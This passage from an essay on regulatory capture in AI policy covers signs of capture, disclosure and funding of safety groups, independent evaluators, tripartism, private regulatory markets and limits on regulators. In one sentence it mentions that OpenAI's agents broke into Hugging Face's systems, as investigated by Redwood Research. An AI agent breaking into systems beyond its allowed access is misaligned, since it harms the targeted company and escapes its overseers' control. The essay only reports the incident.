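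A standard this strict will miss some real capture, as Carpenter and Moss admit. Proof of intent tends to arrive late, as it did with Philip Morris, whose plans became public only because people sued. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, an article in a public administration journal, adds that scholars have never found an objective way to identify capture, because the usual definitions contain a value judgment. Lawmakers who must vote soon can't wait for either problem to be solved, so they have to rely on signs, each of which has a possible innocent explanation.

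### The signs

| Sign | Where to look | Innocent explanation | The 2026 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group hides its sponsor | Campaign finance filings, the group's website, its first email to recruits | The sponsor thought its name would distract people from a cause they do support | OpenAI's name did not appear on the website of its California coalition |
| A group's demands move toward a donor's | Old versions of its demands, and board minutes from before and after the grant | Events changed the group's mind, or the donor chose a group that was already moving | No clear case, since PauseAI still wants a pause and Encode attacked Anthropic's draft |
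| A bill matches a company's text | Leaked drafts, comment letters, software that compares documents | Staff borrowed good wording, or both texts copied an older law | Anthropic gave its draft to congressional offices, but no lawmaker is known to have introduced it |
| Existing products escape the rule | Effective dates, and the definition of a new model | Lawmakers dislike taking away things that people use | The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay could have this effect, though a new regulator does need time to start |
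| Federal law overrides state law, and officials cannot update the federal standard | The preemption clause, read beside the clause on who may write rules | One national rule costs less to follow than many | Anthropic's draft had both features, while the bills before Congress leave stronger state laws in place |
| Incumbents run the body that sets standards | Who sits on its board, who pays for it, and who employs the people writing its tests | Few other people understand the models | No such body has legal force yet |
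| Critics lose funds or access | Grants that end early, and evaluators who stop receiving models | The money ran out, or the work was poor | No known case, though OpenAI subpoenaed several critics in 2025 |

A single sign of capture is usually evidence of either intent or an effect on policy, but not both. A hidden sponsor is good evidence of intent, but the front group may have failed to change policy. An exemption for existing products does change policy, but the exemption alone doesn't establish who asked for it. The case is strong when several signs concern the same clause. For example, the menthol exemption in the 2009 tobacco law is suspicious because it protected a large part of the market and the leading company had negotiated the bill.

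Bill text that matches an interest group's draft is the easiest sign of capture to check and probably the easiest to overrate. In 2019, USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity compared state bills with model legislation written by interest groups and found at least 10,000 bills over eight years that were copied almost entirely from the models. More than 2,100 of them became law. Industries had supplied many of the models, but so had advocacy groups of the left and the right. Copying is normal for overworked legislatures, so it is more useful to check whether the copied clause differs from what the bill's supporters asked for.

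Cultural capture is a form of influence that would leave almost no sign. James Kwak, a contributor to Carpenter and Moss's book, uses the term for officials absorbing an industry's view of the world so thoroughly that they sincerely believe they serve the public by advancing the industry's agenda. Experts raised a version of it, influence through status, in 7 of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues conducted. An official who studied with AI researchers, admires them and may want to join them later could come to agree with a company about audits without any lobbying.

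An honest official can look captured. Nolan McCarty uses a formal model to show that regulators of a complicated industry depend on companies for information, and that their decisions may favor those companies even when the regulators want only to serve the public. The remedy depends on whether an agency is colluding with companies or lacks knowledge. Splitting its powers among several agencies makes collusion harder, but it spreads scarce experts more thinly, so an agency that only lacked knowledge would rely on companies even more.

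### Safeguards inside campaign groups

**Disclosure** is the easiest safeguard, but it works only if the right people see it. OpenAI registered its coalition with the state with "OpenAI" in the name, yet two member groups joined without knowing the company was involved. A sponsor's name should appear in the first message to a possible endorser and on the page that lists the members. Federal agencies could also ask every organization that comments on a rule to name any companies funding it that the rule would affect, so that officials would not have to match tax records as *Hall of Mirrors* did.

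When the information reaches people who care, it can change behavior quickly. The OpenAI employees who pressured Greg Brockman, as Lovely described, could point to his gift to Leading the Future because it was in public filings.

Disclosure rules can hurt weak groups. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not make the NAACP hand over the names of its members, because members whose names had come out before had lost jobs and faced threats. A sensible rule would require disclosure from companies and large donors but not from ordinary members.

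**Limits on company money.** Between 2007 and 2010, the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, accepted about $26 million for its campaign against coal, mostly from people connected to Chesapeake Energy, a natural gas company. Gas competes with coal, so the company and the club wanted the same power plants closed. A new director, Michael Brune, ended the arrangement in 2010 and gave up a further $30 million that the donors had promised. The club's members learned of the donations only in 2012, when Time magazine reported them.

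The money doesn't seem to have caused the club's opposition to coal, which began earlier. But it did pay for a much bigger campaign against coal while the donor sold gas, and local members who were fighting gas wells had reason to feel betrayed. Refusing the rest of the money was expensive even for one of the country's largest environmental groups. A small AI safety group that turned down a gift of similar importance might have to close.

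Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Stan puts the next wave of AI safety funding at $40 billion a year and reports that it depends on two stock market listings. If so, the people who check AI companies will be better funded when those companies' shares do well. A ban on corporate gifts would not remove this dependence, because the money will come from individuals and foundations.

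Groups that can't afford to refuse company money can still insist on conditions. In November 2026 OpenAI promised $2 million to an international research network on children and AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* reports that the teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative or inconclusive findings. These terms are far better than those on which the company recruited its California coalition, but they still give the donor some say over the subject. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* says the money is for tools that measure AI's risks and opportunities for the young. That work is useful, but it will not determine who is liable when a product harms a child.

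A group could guard against capture by publishing, before any bill appears, the clauses a bill must include to avoid its opposition. If its demands later changed, outsiders could see the change and the group would have to explain it. When Common Sense Media merged its ballot measure with OpenAI's, outsiders could see what it had given up, such as the school phone ban, because its own measure was already on file.

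The drawback of setting a public minimum is rigidity, which was Anton Leicht's objection to building a movement around a pause. A minimum that specifies who must prove what, and to whom, would be safer than one that specifies a technical limit. But negotiators who announce any minimum still show the other side exactly how little to offer.

**Member votes.** A company finds it harder to win over thousands of members than one director. But votes work only if members know who funds the group. In 1998 Sierra Club members voted by about 60% to 40% to stay neutral on immigration. In 2004 the Los Angeles Times reported that David Gelbaum, who had given the club more than $100 million, had told its director in the mid-1990s that it would never get another dollar if it came out against immigration. The members apparently agreed with Gelbaum, but they had voted without knowing about his threat.

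Member votes are slow, and opponents can join a group with open membership in large numbers. In 2004, activists who wanted less immigration tried to take over the Sierra Club's board by urging sympathizers to join, but they lost after an unusually high turnout. The AI safety groups that lawmakers consult most have staff, boards and mailing lists, and would need to recruit voting members before they could hold such votes.

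### Safeguards in the rules

Even if a group stays independent, the law may still be badly designed. Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, published in the journal AI & Society in August 2025, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture and that few people had examined the problem in detail. It describes the harms and injustices that captured rules could create, such as barriers that entrench large companies, and reviews several proposed remedies. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the paper finds these remedies insufficient or poorly developed.

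Metcalf's argument concerns what could happen, so it would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. It does not need to, because safeguards can be justified before capture is proven. The low opinion of existing remedies also seems right if the aim is to find one safeguard that works alone. But most of them fail in predictable ways, so lawmakers can combine remedies that have different weaknesses.

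**Duties that grow with the developer.** *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes requirements proportional to a system's capability. It also proposes regulatory sandboxes, where start-ups could test products under supervision before the full rules apply, along with free compliance software and grants for university and nonprofit developers. The free software would reduce the fixed cost of compliance. In the earlier example, where a $10 million duty took 10% of a small developer's revenue, software that halved the cost would reduce that share to 5% without exempting anyone.

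Which companies a rule exempts can affect safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model of a regulator, a company that builds a general-purpose AI, and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. If the regulator sets a weak safety standard for the specialist alone, the finished product can become less safe than with no rule, probably because the builder does less safety work when it knows the specialist must make up the difference. Suitable standards for both companies produced more safety and better performance than either no regulation or rules for only one of them.

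The result comes from a theoretical model, not from any industry's experience. Still, it is an argument against the exemption an incumbent AI developer would like most, which shifts the duties from the developer to the businesses that use its AI. Exempting small developers near the frontier does less damage, as long as their AI models really are less dangerous.

**Published criteria, deadlines and appeals** help newcomers more than incumbents, who usually have contacts they can call. A small company can learn from written criteria what it must do, and it can appeal a refusal that protects a rival. However, if the exact tests are published, developers can train a model to pass them.

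Drug regulation offers some evidence on how deadlines affect safety reviews. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration, and the agency commits to target dates for its reviews. Review times fell by about half over the following years. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The agency disputed their data, but it is plausible that hurried reviewers make worse decisions.

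Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model if the regulator is late, which gives the company a reason to hope for an understaffed regulator. Congress could instead keep the model off the market and make the agency refund the fee and publicly explain the delay. Waiting would still hurt small developers, but nobody would gain from understaffing the agency.

One safeguard is to use **evaluators whom the company neither chooses nor pays**. It has the best evidence of any safeguard in this section, which comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a random half, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other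 engineers recheck some of the readings. Those auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

Measuring smoke is easier than judging whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and Gujarat had many qualified auditors to choose from. A frontier developer might be randomly assigned a weak evaluator, and if the evaluator changed every year, each new one would spend much of the year learning how the company works. The common fund also needs a levy and an office to run it. Even so, paying evaluators from a fund is a modest change compared with a licensing system, and it directly addresses the fear that auditors will compete for clients by being lenient.

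A law that expires after five years forces Congress to reconsider thresholds that have probably gone out of date. Companies would also have to win their exemptions again. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz argue similarly, in the Carpenter and Moss volume, that regular review of old rules greatly increases what a company must invest to capture one.

But an expiry date favors whoever is still paying attention when it arrives. Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles in 1994 for ten years and then let the ban lapse in 2004, although polls found that most Americans wanted to keep it. AI companies will have lobbyists in 2032, while the public's alarm may have faded. A compulsory review that leaves the old rule in force until Congress replaces it keeps most of the benefit of an expiry date without letting the rule lapse by default.

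### Giving the public a seat

News coverage protects the public for a while, but an agency makes most of its decisions when no reporters are present. Moss and Carpenter cite research showing that Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste in 1980, against strong opposition from the chemical industry, after reports about Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump. They also cite a study in which mine safety regulators became more aggressive after highly publicized disasters.

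*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposes a permanent safeguard against capture called tripartism. The law would give a public interest group the right to see all the information the regulator has, take part in the regulator's negotiations with companies, and sue or prosecute under the statute as the regulator could.

*Tripartism*, a 1991 article by Ayres and Braithwaite, addresses a dilemma in regulation. Regulators and companies that deal with each other repeatedly can learn to cooperate, and a company that trusts its inspector will admit a problem early, but the same familiarity also encourages capture and corruption. The usual remedies are to limit officials' discretion, make one agency cover many industries and rotate its staff, but these all destroy the cooperation too. If a third party is watching, officials can stay on good terms with a company with less risk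 of betraying the public. The article even concludes that some forms of capture are desirable, namely those in which both sides give up a fight that was hurting everyone.

Companies could capture the watchdog group itself. Ayres and Braithwaite propose keeping the group's seat open to challenge, so that a rival could displace one that had grown too close to the companies. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their book, argues that this is too hopeful because they underrate the subtle and varied ways interest groups exert influence. It also doubts that their reforms would make regulation serve the general welfare any better.

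The critique is serious for AI, because a seat with legal powers would be very valuable to a donor. If the group holding it depended on philanthropy, donors could try to influence it through gifts like those described in *Hall of Mirrors*. A mandatory fee on developers should therefore fund the group, so that it does not have to ask them for money. The idea has precedent, since most American states already pay a consumer advocate to argue against utility companies that seek higher electricity prices. Wei and colleagues likewise recommend independent funding, more technical expertise outside the industry and better access to policymakers for civil society.

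Daniel Schwarcz studied programs of this kind in insurance regulation. According to Moss and Carpenter's summary, he found that for the programs to work, the representatives need a common purpose, a clear focus, legitimacy and expertise. Few groups concerned with AI have all four. Opponents of data centers have the members, Encode and LawAI have the lawyers, and PauseAI wants something that neither electricity campaigners nor auditors are asking for. Whoever chose the group would also be deciding which part of the public it represented, and Carpenter and Moss accept that activists too can bend a rule away from what most people want.

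### Competing private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose instead that the government set the outcome it wants and license private regulators that can achieve it. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which one and could switch. For biological weapons, the required outcome might be high confidence that nobody outside a government could use a model to help make a listed toxin. An expert panel would decide which testing firms met that standard and revoke the licences of those that stopped meeting it.

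Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market. They first published the idea in December 2019, before Anthropic existed, so it is hard to see as the company's invention. Part of the idea is already in the FRONTIER Act, which would license verifiers.

The attraction is that competition among private regulators would fund better testing tools while the government keeps control of the goal. Hadfield and Clark warn that a private regulator that wants business may help its clients cheat, as credit rating agencies did before 2008, and that only a well-funded government can catch it. They also warn that two or three developers can't support a competitive market. A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, puts the number of American firms building frontier systems at five to ten.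 If eight developers were split evenly among four regulators, each regulator would have two clients and would lose about half its income if one left. Hadfield and Clark also expect the government to save effort by overseeing five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, but with so few frontier developers, it would save little or none.

How the government pays regulators may matter as much as how many there are. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a game-theory model in which companies see how thorough their regulator is before deciding whether to develop AI safely. Because good testing is expensive, a thorough regulator in the model earns 1 unit less per company than a lax one, which never catches unsafe development.

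Suppose the government offers 3 units per company and companies behave safely only when their regulator is thorough. The table shows what each kind of regulator earns.

| What the government pays for | Thorough regulator | Lax regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Catching a violation | −1 | 0 |
| Every company supervised, unless the regulator missed a violation | 2 | 0 |

Under a bounty for catching violations, a thorough regulator deters its companies from committing them, finds nothing and loses money. Regulators then stop being thorough, and companies stop being safe. Bova and colleagues instead recommend "vigilant incentives", which pay good regulators even when they prevent violations.

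This safeguard relies on the government to discover violations that a lax regulator missed. With a payment of 3, officials would have to discover more than a third of them, or regulators would earn more by being lax. That would be hard for an agency that hired private regulators partly because it lacked the experts to test AI models itself. The theoretical model also leaves out friendship, future jobs and lobbying.

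A third design would let the industry regulate itself under federal supervision, as American stockbrokers do through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Lawfare published the proposal, and a version on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, explains how the regulatory body would get expertise. Companies would fund the body, which would let it pay market wages, and they could lend their safety staff to the committees that write audit rules. The proposal acknowledges that capture is a real concern but argues that every scheme faces it and that a formal, public process is better than the current opaque lobbying.

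Visible influence is better than hidden influence, but a committee on which the leading developers' employees write the audit rules would make one of the signs in the table permanent by statute. FINRA reduces this danger by giving people from outside the industry a majority over industry members on its board. An AI body would have trouble filling the outside seats, because so many people who understand the models work for the companies, used to, or own their shares.

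### Protection from the regulator

A strong regulator could also abuse its power, which is the danger that companies prefer to talk about. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* observes that proposals for governing AI rarely address it. A government office with power over the leading developers could use safety reporting to spy on their capabilities, force them to work with intelligence services, demand hidden access to their models, or punish a company that had fallen out of political favor. American AI policy has already changed sharply between two administrations, so nobody can assume that the official in charge will care about safety.

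The simplest safeguard against capture is to give regulators weak powers. Anthropic's draft bill does this by requiring the government to win in court before it can stop a model. But weak powers also protect a reckless company from an honest official. Allowing emergency orders followed by a prompt hearing, as with grounded aircraft, would avoid most of this problem.

Courts are less reliable when the regulator has done too little. Elizabeth Magill, another of Carpenter and Moss's contributors, values judges because they have lifetime tenure and are more independent of political actors than regulators are, but points out that review comes only after a decision and only if someone with the legal right to sue brings a case. A company whose model the government has blocked always has that right, but people who fear a model the government has allowed usually don't, because they can't show that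 it has injured them. Judges would therefore hear mostly from companies, and would correct excessive strictness far more often than excessive leniency. The right to sue that Ayres and Braithwaite propose would reduce the imbalance but would bring more lawsuits, some from groups that want to stop AI development altogether.
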